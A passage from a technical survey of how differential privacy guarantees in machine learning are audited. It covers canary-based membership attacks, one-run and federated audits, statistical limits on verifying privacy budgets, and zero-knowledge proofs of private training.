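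In the 2021 tests, access to the intermediate models added little unless the auditor could also change the canary during training, partly because the attack used those models only to check the error on the canary. The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues instead measured how far each noisy update pointed in the direction of the canary's gradient. Using only designed examples, they came close to stated budgets of up to 10 for at least one type of image network, but a large gap remained for a simpler network.

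These stronger forms of access are realistic in federated learning, because clients receive intermediate models. A hospital that takes part in every round sees all of these models and can work out the noisy average update from the difference between consecutive ones. It also computes its own update, so it can send any update it likes, subject to clipping. A low result from an audit of the finished model alone would be weak evidence of what such a hospital could learn about the others.

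An attacker who controls a single phone observes much less, because a phone usually joins only a few rounds. But the server has access to every round, and an attacker who controls many phones could observe most of them.

### Using the shape of the noise

The 2023 audit also reduced the number of observations, from 100 million to about 1,000 in the same test. The formula for ε works for any kind of program, so it has to allow for the strangest possible behaviour. An auditor who knows that the noise is Gaussian can instead estimate the distance between two bell curves, one for outputs with the canary and one for outputs without it. Measured in standard deviations, this distance is

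μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The same condition for Gaussian noise that gave the required noise on activations then converts μ to ε.

Nasr and colleagues give an example with a true ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false alarm rate of 23%, the best possible attack detects about 31% of the canaries. The general formula gives an ε of 0.3 for these rates, which makes the program look much more private than it is. The Gaussian formula gives a μ of about 0.24 and an ε close to 1.

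The auditor can collect an observation from every training step instead of every training run. At each step, the program computes one noisy gradient without the canary and another with it. The canary is a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one coordinate, where it equals the clipping norm. After rescaling, the observations average 0 without the canary and 1 with it, with a standard deviation of σ in both cases. Two training runs then provide enough data for an audit that would otherwise take thousands of runs.

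For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with a stated ε of 8, the general formula gave 3.63. The Gaussian approach gave 5.80 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.09 with a Bayesian method, which usually gives higher values but has a less clear statistical guarantee. The audit can also detect small errors in the noise. It found that a program with a stated ε of 1.27 really had one of 1.57, while older methods missed the error even at 2.17.

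The audit is this efficient because it assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the losses from single steps add up as the proof says. Its formula can give wrong answers for a program that adds another kind of noise. It also measures the loss in one step and relies on the usual accounting for the rest. In most of the tests, the canary took part in every step, so Nasr and colleagues warn that the audit would probably miss an error in how the program samples its data. An operator who shuffled the data but stated the ε for independent sampling could pass the audit.

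### How close audits have come

The table lists some of the main results. The datasets, confidence levels and formulas differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Audit | Data | The auditor's access | Stated ε | ε shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2020 | Shopping records | Final model, designed examples | 4 | 0.46 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Photographs | Final model's answers, ordinary example | 4 | 0.31 |
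| Same | Chosen by the auditor | Every update, full control | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Photographs | Every update, inserted gradient | 8 | 5.80–7.09 |
| Same | Photographs | Final model, designed example | 8 | about 1.6 |

Most of the lower bounds in the 2020 audit were within a factor of about 12 of the stated ε. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that better proofs had already lowered the provable ε of DP-SGD more than a thousandfold, and that their audit ruled out another improvement on that scale. A year later, a lower bound of 3.6 for a stated ε of 4 left almost no room for improvement. Any better proof would have to assume a weaker attacker, such as one who sees only the final model.

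Earlier audits of final models gave such low estimates of ε that the true value might have been far below the stated one. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that much of the gap between the estimated and stated ε came from the starting weights. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, but earlier auditors had used random ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the model without privacy on similar data, so ordinary examples had small gradients in the private phase and the canary's gradient stood out.

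| Data, at a stated ε of 10 | ε shown with random starting weights | ε shown with chosen starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.69 | 4.96 |

Training on only 1,000 records raised the results to 7.21 and 6.95. When only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, the audit gave 8.30 with chosen weights for that layer and 7.69 with random ones.

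An attacker could plausibly choose the starting weights. Many operators start private training from a model someone else published, and in federated learning the server supplies the first model. A client that worries about a dishonest server therefore shouldn't rely on the low results from tests that start with random weights.

These figures also depend on the assumption of Gaussian noise. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only 100 models with the canary and 100 without it for each result in the table. Even a perfect attack on that many models could show an ε of no more than 3.3 without the assumption, compared with about 21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with it. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also chose the cut-off using the same models that produced the result, so strictly speaking the lower bound isn't valid. This is common practice, and it matters less under the Gaussian formula, where any cut-off should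 give about the same answer.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In a classic audit, the auditor fixes the number of runs in advance. Too few can leave the question open, and too many waste computing power. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, let the auditor stop at any point. Their test works like a series of bets against the stated budget. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and collects outputs in pairs, one from each dataset. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by

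1 + λ · (difference between the two scores − τ)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and τ is the largest average difference that the stated ε and δ allow. The test uses earlier pairs to set how it scores an output and how much it bets. If the stated budget is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. An auditor can stop and reject the budget once the money reaches 20 units.

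González and colleagues tried the test on four faulty programs that compute an average with a stated ε of 0.01. It caught three of them every time, after an average of about 190 to 330 pairs, and the fourth in 85% of attempts. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the four even with 500,000 observations. In DP-SGD, every training step can provide a pair, so the auditor may be able to stop a faulty run before it finishes. The test rejected an ε of 0.01 per step for a non-private version of DP-SGD after about 60 observations.

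The test is much weaker at larger values of ε. After 2,500 observations of the same non-private program, it had shown an ε of only 0.59 per step. It measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are overall, and even a moderate ε allows them to be far apart. As calculated earlier, one participation with σ = 7 has an ε of 0.98 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the noise is correct, an attacker's detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 6 percentage points. But an ε of 0.98 allows a difference of 45 points, and the test can't reject the budget until the difference exceeds that. The noise would have to be more than eight times too small for the test to detect the error, however long it ran.

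*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same idea to guarantees that state the whole curve of allowed error rates instead of one pair of ε and δ, so fewer faults can escape detection. The method needed only about 10–25% as many samples at small ε on the faulty averaging programs that a parallel project used. It can also be added to existing audits, including those that insert many canaries into a single training run. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) introduced that approach in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* to avoid retraining.

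### What a low result means

Suppose an audit shows an ε of 1.6 for a program with a stated ε of 8. The auditor can't tell from the number alone why the two differ. The attack may have been weak, or the auditor may have had too few runs. The proof may also be loose, so that the true ε is below 8 for every attacker. Or the program may protect people well against attackers with the auditor's level of access, but not against stronger ones.

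A low measured ε can result from a weak attack. For example, the white-square canary gave an ε of at most 0.11 for training without noise, which has no finite ε. Better attacks have also overturned low results. For CIFAR-10, an operator who took the 0.69 in the table above as the true ε would have underestimated it by a factor of at least seven if an attacker could choose the starting weights.

But some low results do reflect real privacy. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a small network without noise from fixed starting weights, their attack succeeded every time and gave an ε of 4.54, the highest value that 500 runs of each kind could show at 99% confidence. With ordinary random starting weights and a clipping norm of 1, the same attack gave only 0.42. Not knowing the starting weights makes the attacker's task harder, and the proof does not account for this. Two programs with the same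 stated ε can also differ in how much they reveal. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* cites work by Hu and colleagues, who found that leakage varied significantly with the training settings.

One way to judge a low result is to run the same attack on a copy of the program with the noise removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real program is almost no evidence of privacy. If it succeeds easily without noise and fails with it, the noise is at least stopping this attack. Untried attacks might still succeed, and Jagielski and colleagues consider it hopeless to anticipate them all. They compare audits to codebreaking, in which people gain some trust in a cipher as it survives attacks, although no number of failed attacks proves it secure.

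Some researchers have relied on failed attacks anyway. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues cited researchers who had trained language models with an ε of 100,000 because known attacks did badly.

### Verifying a budget is as hard as breaking it

A better attack can reduce the uncertainty, but any test of this kind has limits. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked how many times a tester would have to run an unknown program to verify its guarantee. They required the tester, with probability at least two thirds, to accept a program that meets the guarantee and to reject one that misses it by more than some margin α. The tester may accept or reject a program that misses it by less.

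They proved that if such a tester needs r outputs per dataset, then an attacker can use r outputs to break any program that misses the guarantee by more than α. Here, "break" means to distinguish, with probability at least two thirds, between two datasets that differ in one record.

The proof uses the tester to build an attack. Suppose the program fails on the datasets D and D′. An attacker knows the program and has r of its outputs, all from one of these two datasets, and wants to find out which. The attacker runs the program on D to produce another r outputs and gives both sets to the tester. If the unknown outputs also came from D, the tester is comparing D with itself and accepts. If they came from D′, it detects the failure and rejects. The attacker can therefore identify the dataset from the tester's verdict.

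Therefore, if no attacker could exploit a program's failure with r outputs, no tester can reliably find it with r outputs either. A strong guarantee is meant to ensure that attackers learn little even from many outputs, and a program that just misses such a guarantee is still hard to attack, so stronger guarantees take more runs to verify.

The attacker in this proof has an unusual advantage, because each of the r outputs comes from the same data with fresh noise. Someone attacking a real model usually has only one training run to work with. Even if an auditor could verify a budget in 1,000 runs, an attacker might not be able to break it after one.

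### From difficult to impossible

Gilbert and McMillan also worked out how many runs a tester needs. In the table, n is the number of possible outputs of the program, and β is the probability of the least likely one. The figures are runs per dataset, leaving out constant factors and factors that depend on ε.

| Guarantee | The tester sees only outputs | The tester also has a description of the program |
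|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | No finite number is enough | At least 1/(βα²); (ln n)/(α²β²) is enough |
| δ above 0 | At least the larger of 1/α² and roughly n; n/α² is enough | √n/α² is enough |

With δ = 0, very rare outputs make verification impossible. Suppose a program prints a code once in a trillion runs on dataset D. If it does the same on D′, the two datasets may be perfectly indistinguishable. If it never prints the code on D′, anyone who sees the code knows that the data was D, and the program satisfies no finite ε. A tester would need about a trillion runs to notice the difference, and a dishonest operator could make the code too rare to detect in any given number of runs.

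With δ above 0, the definition allows such rare events, so verification becomes possible in principle. But the margin α now applies to δ, so the test is useful only if α isn't much larger than δ. The tester then needs at least about 1/δ² runs on each dataset. For δ = 10⁻⁸, a value Gilbert and McMillan consider typical, that is 10¹⁶ runs, which would take more than 300 million years at one run per second. Google's keyboard models use δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the number to 10²⁰. With α = 0.01, a tester would need only about 10,000 runs by this part of the bound, but might accept a program that publishes someone's full record in one run in a hundred.

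The other part of the bound, the number of possible outputs, is a bigger problem for machine learning. A model with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible outputs, a number with more than nine million digits. Practical audits avoid this problem by reducing each model to one of two outputs, a guess of "canary present" or "canary absent", but they then test one attack rather than the guarantee.

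These figures are also for a single pair of datasets, while the guarantee covers every pair. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that to verify privacy efficiently from outputs alone, the tester must accept a δ that is not extremely small and a guarantee that may fail for a small share of datasets. That share could include datasets containing people with unusual records, who often most need protection.

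In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) extended the negative result for δ = 0. They showed that, without assumptions about the program, no method that uses only its outputs can estimate ε reliably, however little precision or confidence the user asks for. They proved this for local noise and noted that it carries over to central noise. Audits can still find violations, but none is guaranteed to find every one.

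### What assumptions, descriptions and source code add

Gorla and colleagues also showed that estimation becomes possible if the probabilities of nearby outputs can't differ too sharply. A tester can then sort the outputs into ranges, count how many fall into each, and compare the counts for two inputs. In one of their experiments, this worked with about 1/400 of the samples their theory required.

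But the assumption may come only from the operator, who could lie about it. If the estimate contradicts the stated ε, Gorla and colleagues conclude that the operator has lied about either ε or the smoothness of the outputs. If the estimate agrees, the operator may have been honest or may have hidden a rare output between the samples. They offer a check that catches some false claims of smoothness but misses those close to the truth.

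The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues makes the same kind of trade. It needs only 1,000 observations because it assumes the shape of the noise is known. That assumption is reasonable for a developer looking for mistakes in their own code, but not for an outsider who suspects the operator of cheating, since the shape of the noise is one of the things in doubt.

A full description of the program helps even if the tester doesn't trust it. The tester can check on paper that the described program is private, then run the real one to see whether its outputs match the description. Checking outputs against a known pattern takes fewer runs than discovering the pattern, which is why √n replaces n in the table. For a million-parameter model, √n still has almost five million digits. A partial description may not help at all. Gilbert and McMillan proved that when δ = 0, a tester who knows the correct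 average of the outputs for each dataset still can't verify the guarantee.

A proof about the source code can cover every dataset and output, including those that would never appear in a feasible number of runs. Gorla and colleagues describe a tool called CheckDP that takes a program and its stated ε and produces either a proof that the program satisfies that ε or a counterexample. But many companies treat their code as a trade secret, and a client who can read it still needs a way to check that the server is running the same code.

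## Auditing within a single training run

Operators can't repeat a federated or very large training run thousands of times for an audit, so Steinke and colleagues found a way to collect all the observations from one run. Differential privacy is defined for a single record, but a run uses many, so an auditor can play the guessing game on thousands of them at once.

### A coin flip for every canary

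The audit goes like this:

1. Prepare m canaries.
2. Flip a fair coin for each one, and add it to the training data only if the coin lands heads.
3. Train the model once.
4. Give every canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned from it, such as how far its error fell during training.
5. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest. Make no guess about the rest.
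6. Count the guesses, r, and the correct ones, v.

Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are 1 to 1. If δ is zero, the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The guesses all come from the same model, so they may depend on each other, but this limit holds for each guess whatever happened with the others. The auditor can't do better, on the whole, than r independent guesses that are each right with that probability. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the largest ε for which

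P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v] ≤ 0.05

Suppose all 1,000 guesses are correct. The condition becomes (e^ε/(e^ε + 1))^1000 = 0.05, so e^ε/(e^ε + 1) is 0.997, e^ε is about 333, and ε is about 5.8. The table gives the results for less successful attacks.

| Correct guesses out of 1,000 | ε shown |
|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 2.0 |
| 990 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |

A perfect classic audit with 1,000 runs of each kind gives about the same result, an ε of 5.6. To show an ε of 8, the auditor would need about 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

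The coin flips must be separate because an auditor who added or removed all 1,000 canaries together would have to divide the result by 1,000, as with copies of a single canary.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 canaries and access to every noisy update. Each canary was a single-coordinate gradient, as in the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues. For stated budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit showed an ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively.

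Some of the gap would remain even with the best possible attack. In an idealised example, Steinke and colleagues gave each of 100,000 canaries its own Gaussian noise, with a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best result was an ε of only 2.68, from 1,510 guesses of which 1,439 were correct. Only about five of the 100,000 canaries would have a privacy loss as large as 4.38. To get a statistically convincing result, the auditor also has to guess about many canaries with smaller privacy losses, which are harder to guess correctly.

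The bound also has to allow for δ, which permits a program to occasionally fail completely. In one run, such a failure could reveal many canaries at once, so the bound has to multiply δ by hundreds or thousands.

### Three kinds of leak that one run can miss

A classic audit can get arbitrarily close to the true ε, given enough runs and the right pair of datasets. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that this isn't true of one-run audits, however good the attack. They illustrated why with three simple programs. None satisfies any finite ε when δ is zero, yet a one-run auditor can do little better than guess at random.

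The first program picks one record at random and publishes it, so the auditor learns everything about one canary but can only guess at random about the others. A single correct guess doesn't prove a leak, because a random guess is correct half the time. A one-run audit can therefore miss harm that falls on only a few people.

The second program publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. On average, the auditor can get at most ½ + p/2 of the guesses right, which is 50.5% if p is 1%. Any audit with few runs has this weakness.

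The third program takes one bit from each person and publishes only their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all the bits except yours can work out yours exactly. The auditor doesn't know the other bits, because independent coin flips set them all, so the XOR doesn't help the auditor guess any one of them. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference.

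Letting the auditor abstain mostly solves the first problem, provided enough canaries are badly exposed. Keinan and colleagues proved that a one-run audit can approach the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with a privacy loss close to ε grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries.

For DP-SGD, they single out interference as the main remaining obstacle, because the algorithm publishes sums. Suppose 100 canaries each push the same parameter by one unit, and the coin flips include 53 of them. The update shows a total push of 53 plus noise. An attacker who knew 99 of the coin flips could subtract those canaries' pushes and look for the last one, and the privacy guarantee has to hold against that attacker. The auditor knows none of the flips and can learn almost nothing about any one canary from the total.

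A federated server creates the same problem when it averages its clients' updates, because the average mixes each canary client's update with all the others. Local noise reduces accuracy the most, but it is also the easiest arrangement to audit, because each client's noisy report stays separate and canaries don't interfere with each other. Keinan and colleagues proved that one-run audits of systems with local noise can get arbitrarily close to the true ε when δ is zero.

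Auditors of DP-SGD can avoid most interference between canaries by having each one affect a different parameter, as Steinke and colleagues did. But this limits the number of canaries to the number of parameters. In a simulation with 1,000 parameters and a stated ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues found that audits worked better when several canaries shared each parameter. The audits measured an average ε of 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. With many more than eight, interference outweighed the benefit of adding canaries.

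They also proposed an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the true answer after each guess and can subtract that canary's effect before guessing about the next one. They proved the resulting bound is still valid. In a one-step test, the adaptive audit kept improving as more canaries shared a parameter, while the ordinary audit got worse once more than five shared one.

### From counting guesses to fitting bell curves

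Turning each score into "in" or "out" also discards information, because a canary that barely passes the cut-off counts the same as one far above it. Newer methods use additional assumptions about the program to recover some of that information.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri developed a one-run audit for f-DP, which states a privacy guarantee as a curve of allowed error rates. The curve for Gaussian noise requires large privacy losses to be rare, so the auditor can rule out the strange programs that a single ε and δ would permit. To state the result as an ε, the auditor assumes the program's true curve has the Gaussian shape.

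Agrawal and colleagues dispense with guesses altogether. At every step, their audit measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction. It adds up these measurements over the run and divides by the square root of the number of steps, T. If the program samples each canary with probability q and rescales everything so that C = 1, the scores should follow two bell curves:

- **Canary absent:** mean 0, variance σ²
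- **Canary present:** mean q√T, variance σ² + q(1 − q)

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, q was 0.0819, T was 2,500 and σ was 2.62, so the means were about 4.1 apart, or 1.6 standard deviations. The audit estimates both means and both variances from the scores of 5,000 canaries. It then takes the smallest ε that fits any plausible combination of those four values.

The table compares the three audits on a correct program with a stated ε of 8, and on the three faulty versions described earlier.

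| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | f-DP audit | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise matched to half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Sampling at twice the stated rate | 18.88 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Twice as many steps | 12.12 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

An audit exposes an error only if its result is above the stated value of 8. The first method detected none of the three errors, the f-DP audit detected two, and the Gaussian method detected all three. The Gaussian method also gave higher bounds with 100 canaries than the other two gave with nearly 2,500.

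The three columns differ in certainty. The bound of Steinke and colleagues holds for any program, as long as the auditor fixes the number of guesses in advance. The 6.7 is a lower bound only if the scores follow the two bell curves. This requires every canary's gradient to have length C at every step, which single-coordinate canaries guarantee, and the ordinary training data to contribute nothing in the canaries' directions. Agrawal and colleagues checked the second condition by comparing the real scores with 500 simulations that contained no training data, and found a difference only in the extreme tails, where there were few scores. Their method also chooses its range of plausible values by resampling, which is only approximately correct for a finite number of canaries. As with the earlier Gaussian audits, a dishonest operator could break these assumptions.

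*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guesses but analyses the abstentions differently. An auditor who releases only the best of a huge number of guesses should almost certainly be right, even when the program is quite private. Earlier methods treated that guess as if it had been picked at random. After correcting for this selection, the audit came close to the true ε for Gaussian noise, with and without random sampling, when each canary had its own noise. That setting has no interference, so the result is consistent with the limits Keinan and colleagues proved. On DP-SGD, the method gave higher bounds than the two earlier guessing audits. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) had already given tight bounds, but they are valid only when the guesses are independent, and guesses from one run usually aren't.

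### Picking the best result afterwards

Auditors often try several numbers of guesses, or several cut-offs, and report whichever gives the highest ε. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, show that this practice overstates the audit's confidence. They simulated a program with known privacy and the best possible attack. At 95% confidence, the lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the cut-off was chosen afterwards, it did so in up to 19.4%, which means an auditor could wrongly flag a correct program about one time in five. Collecting more samples made the problem worse.

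They then repeated several published audits with valid methods. At a stated ε of 8, the bound from their run of the original one-run audit fell from 3.57 to about 3.1, and the bound from the f-DP audit fell from 5.18 to 4.39. At a stated ε of 1, the original audit's bound fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Agrawal and colleagues had accounted for the search over cut-offs when they ran these two older audits, and their own method has no cut-off to choose.

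Many-run audits have the same problem, even with the Gaussian formula. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated Annamalai and De Cristofaro's last-layer audit with corrections, the result fell from 9.14 to 8.06 at a stated ε of 10, and from 0.63 to 0.16 at a stated ε of 1. The corrections are cautious, so part of each drop comes from that caution rather than the original error. The uncorrected figures are still useful estimates of leakage, but they aren't certified lower bounds.

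The suggested default is to split the scores into five parts, choose the cut-off on one part, and calculate the bound on the other four. The auditor does this five times and reports the highest bound. Each bound is calculated at a stricter confidence level to account for the five attempts.

### Better canaries, or none

The audits with the highest results insert artificial gradients and read every update. An auditor who can only add ordinary examples has to make them easy to detect. Steinke and colleagues found that, when the auditor sees only the final model, more canaries (examples inserted for the audit) don't always help. Too few give weak statistics, but the model can't memorise them all if there are too many. Training on more non-canary data also made the audit much less effective.

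*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of the canary images by computing how each change would affect the outcome of training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes canaries designed to disturb each other as little as possible. In its tests on CIFAR-10 at a stated ε of 10, both kinds of canary gave clearly higher results than random or mislabelled images. At a stated ε of 1, the results of all the audits were close to zero and varied a lot between runs. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improves the scoring. Some examples are easy even for models that didn't train on them, so the attack predicts a suitable cut-off for each example.

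Zero-run audits, as Dorseuil and colleagues describe them, examine a finished model without a new training run, using records that were in its training data and others that were not. Nobody has to insert canaries, so an auditor could in principle test a model that is already in use. But without coin flips to decide which records go into training, the two groups may differ in other ways. If the unused records are all newer than the training data, an attack can separate the groups by subject matter and appear to detect membership. Some zero-run methods use data that the developer held out from the start, which serves much the same purpose as the coin flips if the split was random. Others try to correct for the difference in dates, so their results depend on how good the correction is.

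### Canaries for federated learning

Two methods for federated learning appeared at about the same time as the first one-run audit. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock introduced *CANIFE* in 2022. It measures one round at a time:

1. The auditor simulates clients on data similar to the real clients' data, and computes their updates.
2. It adjusts an artificial example until the example's gradient is nearly at right angles to all these updates and at least as long as the clipping norm.
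3. It computes noisy sums for the round, some with the canary and some without.
4. It measures how far each sum points in the canary's direction, and estimates ε from the difference between the two groups.
5. It converts that ε into an equivalent amount of noise and uses the normal accounting to combine the rounds.

The right angle in step 2 reduces interference from real clients, because their updates contribute little in the direction the auditor measures. In realistic settings, the measured ε for one round was four to five times smaller than the theoretical one. The measured value estimates how well a particular strong attack does, so the true ε could be higher. The last step also relies on the usual accounting, so an error there would carry over into the total.

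In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues instead measure a whole run, with canaries that need no design:

1. The server adds artificial clients and gives each one a random direction.
2. Whenever an artificial client takes part, its update points in that direction.
3. After training, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each direction and the model's overall change. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.
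4. The auditor fits a bell curve to these cosines and compares it with the curve for random directions that no client used.

The last step doesn't require a second training run, because the distribution of cosines for unused directions can be derived from geometry. In a model with d parameters, these cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

Suppose a model has 4 million parameters, and a single noisy sum with σ = 1 contains 1,000 canaries and no real clients. The noise vector is about 2,000 C long, so a canary's update of length C has an average cosine of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, with the sum. The cosines for unused directions have a standard deviation of 0.0005 as well, so the two distributions of cosines are one standard deviation apart. That converts to an ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the correct value for this noise. The canaries barely interfere with each other, because a model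 this large has room for thousands of random directions that are almost at right angles. The 1,000 canaries therefore add up to a vector only about 32 C long, compared with 2,000 C for the noise.

With 1,000 cosines from one run, the auditor can measure the distance between the curves to within about 6%. However, the result is an estimate based on the best-fitting curve instead of the most cautious plausible one, and it assumes that the curve is bell-shaped. Other directions might also reveal more than random ones.

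If the auditor sees every round, this method uses only each canary's highest score across them. Agrawal and colleagues combine the scores from all the rounds and report higher values for DP-FTRL. Their audit reverses the noise pattern and weights each round by the size of the trace a contribution leaves there. For this algorithm, the scores follow bell curves exactly, provided real clients contribute nothing in the canaries' directions. But each of these canaries takes part only once, while Google's keyboard guarantees cover phones that take part several times. The audit could therefore miss errors in how the operator enforces the limit on participations or the gap between them.

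### Auditing a live federation

One-run audits can test the run that produces the released model, instead of a copy of that run on public data. In a live federation, though, an auditor faces several practical obstacles.

These audits can run under secure aggregation because they need only the noisy sum, which the server receives anyway. But secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the auditor can't check that real clients contribute nothing in the canaries' directions. If the result is worse than expected, the auditor also can't tell whether some clients failed to clip their updates or failed to add their share of the noise.

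Canaries can lower accuracy too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Steinke and colleagues, 5,000 canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8, and Agrawal and colleagues reported a loss of about one point. A federation with millions of phones could probably add 1,000 artificial clients without losing much accuracy, and the calculation above suggests that in a large model their random updates would be small compared with the noise.

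A training run with ten hospitals can't add 1,000 artificial hospitals for an audit. If the guarantee protects a whole hospital and the auditor has only ten canary clients, guessing all ten correctly shows only that ε is at least 1.05. A guarantee for single patients is easier to audit because each hospital can insert many artificial records.

The server also has to let the artificial clients enrol, but a system that makes devices prove they are genuine will reject them. An operator shouldn't simply turn this check off, because it protects real users from a server that fills a round with fakes. A server that lets the canaries in and knows which they are can cheat by adding extra noise in their directions. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator would have to flip the coins in secret and make the canaries look like ordinary clients, which is difficult when their updates are zero in all but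 one coordinate.

Clients could try to audit the server themselves, but a phone receives too little information about training. In Google's 2023 Spanish keyboard model, a phone's participations were at least 526 rounds apart, so the difference between two models it received combined the updates and noise from all the rounds in between. Most clients in a phone network would get a low result even from a badly broken system, so they couldn't distinguish it from a sound one. A hospital that joins every round could run a much stronger audit by planting canaries in its own data.

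## Proofs and attested hardware: checking the process instead of the output

No feasible number of attacks can certify a privacy budget, so some researchers instead look for evidence that a known program clipped the contributions and added the right noise. The evidence can be a cryptographic proof or an attestation, which is a signed report from a processor about the software it is running. This evidence can expose cheating that no test of the output would find. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes backdoors in differential privacy software that raise the privacy loss as much as the attacker wants, while the output looks normal to any outsider with realistic computing power.

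### Random numbers that nobody can choose

A trainer can follow every step of DP-SGD and still cheat by choosing the random numbers. For example, it could train with many different seeds and publish only the most accurate model. It could also use the choice of seed to leak data. Each seed gives a slightly different model, so to reveal 20 bits about a patient, the trainer could try seeds until the last binary digits of the first 20 parameters matched those bits. This would take about a million tries, and the noise in the resulting model would look ordinary.

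The auditor can't simply pick the seed, because anyone who knows it can subtract the noise. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, therefore have the two parties create it together:

1. The trainer picks a random number k and sends the auditor a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides k, and the trainer can't change k afterwards.
2. The auditor picks a random number r and sends it to the trainer.
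3. The trainer flips every bit of k where r has a 1, and uses the result as the seed. If k is 0110 and r is 1011, the seed is 1101.

The trainer fixes k before seeing r, so it cannot steer the result. The auditor doesn't know the seed because it never sees k.

Commitments are secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard for a cheater to solve. Biswas and Cormode (2022) proved in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that verified noise requires such an assumption. If two parties could produce fair random bits that one of them keeps hidden, they could reveal those bits to flip a fair coin together. That is known to be impossible when both have unlimited computing power.

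*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an auditor to be online by replacing r with a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the commitment and the details of the training step. But the trainer can compute this hash too, so it can try a million values of k before publishing a commitment. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the commitment prevents this, but it binds the trainer only once it is public. For the remaining risk, they suggest adding public randomness to the hash, for example from a service that regularly publishes random numbers. This works if the random number appears after the commitment is published.

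### A proof of private training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation on secret inputs was done correctly, without revealing the inputs. In Confidential-DPproof, the trainer commits to its dataset and agrees with the auditor on the batch size, clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate and number of steps. After creating the seed, it proves that in every step it

- formed the batch using the seed,
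- computed each example's gradient separately and clipped it,
- generated Gaussian noise from the seed and added it to the sum, and
- updated the parameters with the result.

The noise comes from the Box–Muller formula. If u₁ and u₂ are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂) follows a standard normal distribution, and multiplying it by σC gives the required noise.

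The auditor learns that the trainer ran DP-SGD with the agreed settings on the committed data, but doesn't see the data, the parameters or the noise. The auditor then calculates ε from the settings with a standard accounting method.

These proofs are slow. Shamsabadi and colleagues took about 100 hours to run the 225 steps that trained a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs to 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55. After 4 hours, the model had reached 80% accuracy at ε = 0.18. They trained only a logistic regression, a single layer of weights, on features from a large network. That network had already been trained on public images, and the proof did not cover it.

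The time to prove the gradient for one example grows with the number of input features and reaches 3.07 seconds at 8,192 features. VaultGemma's training run processed about 52 billion sequences. Proving that many gradients at this speed would take about 5,000 years, even if the model were a logistic regression rather than a billion-parameter language model.

The certificate also doesn't establish that ε is 0.55. It proves that the program ran correctly, but the program shuffles the data, while the accounting method assumes independent sampling. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that their protocol could support independent sampling with negligible overhead.

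### Newer proofs

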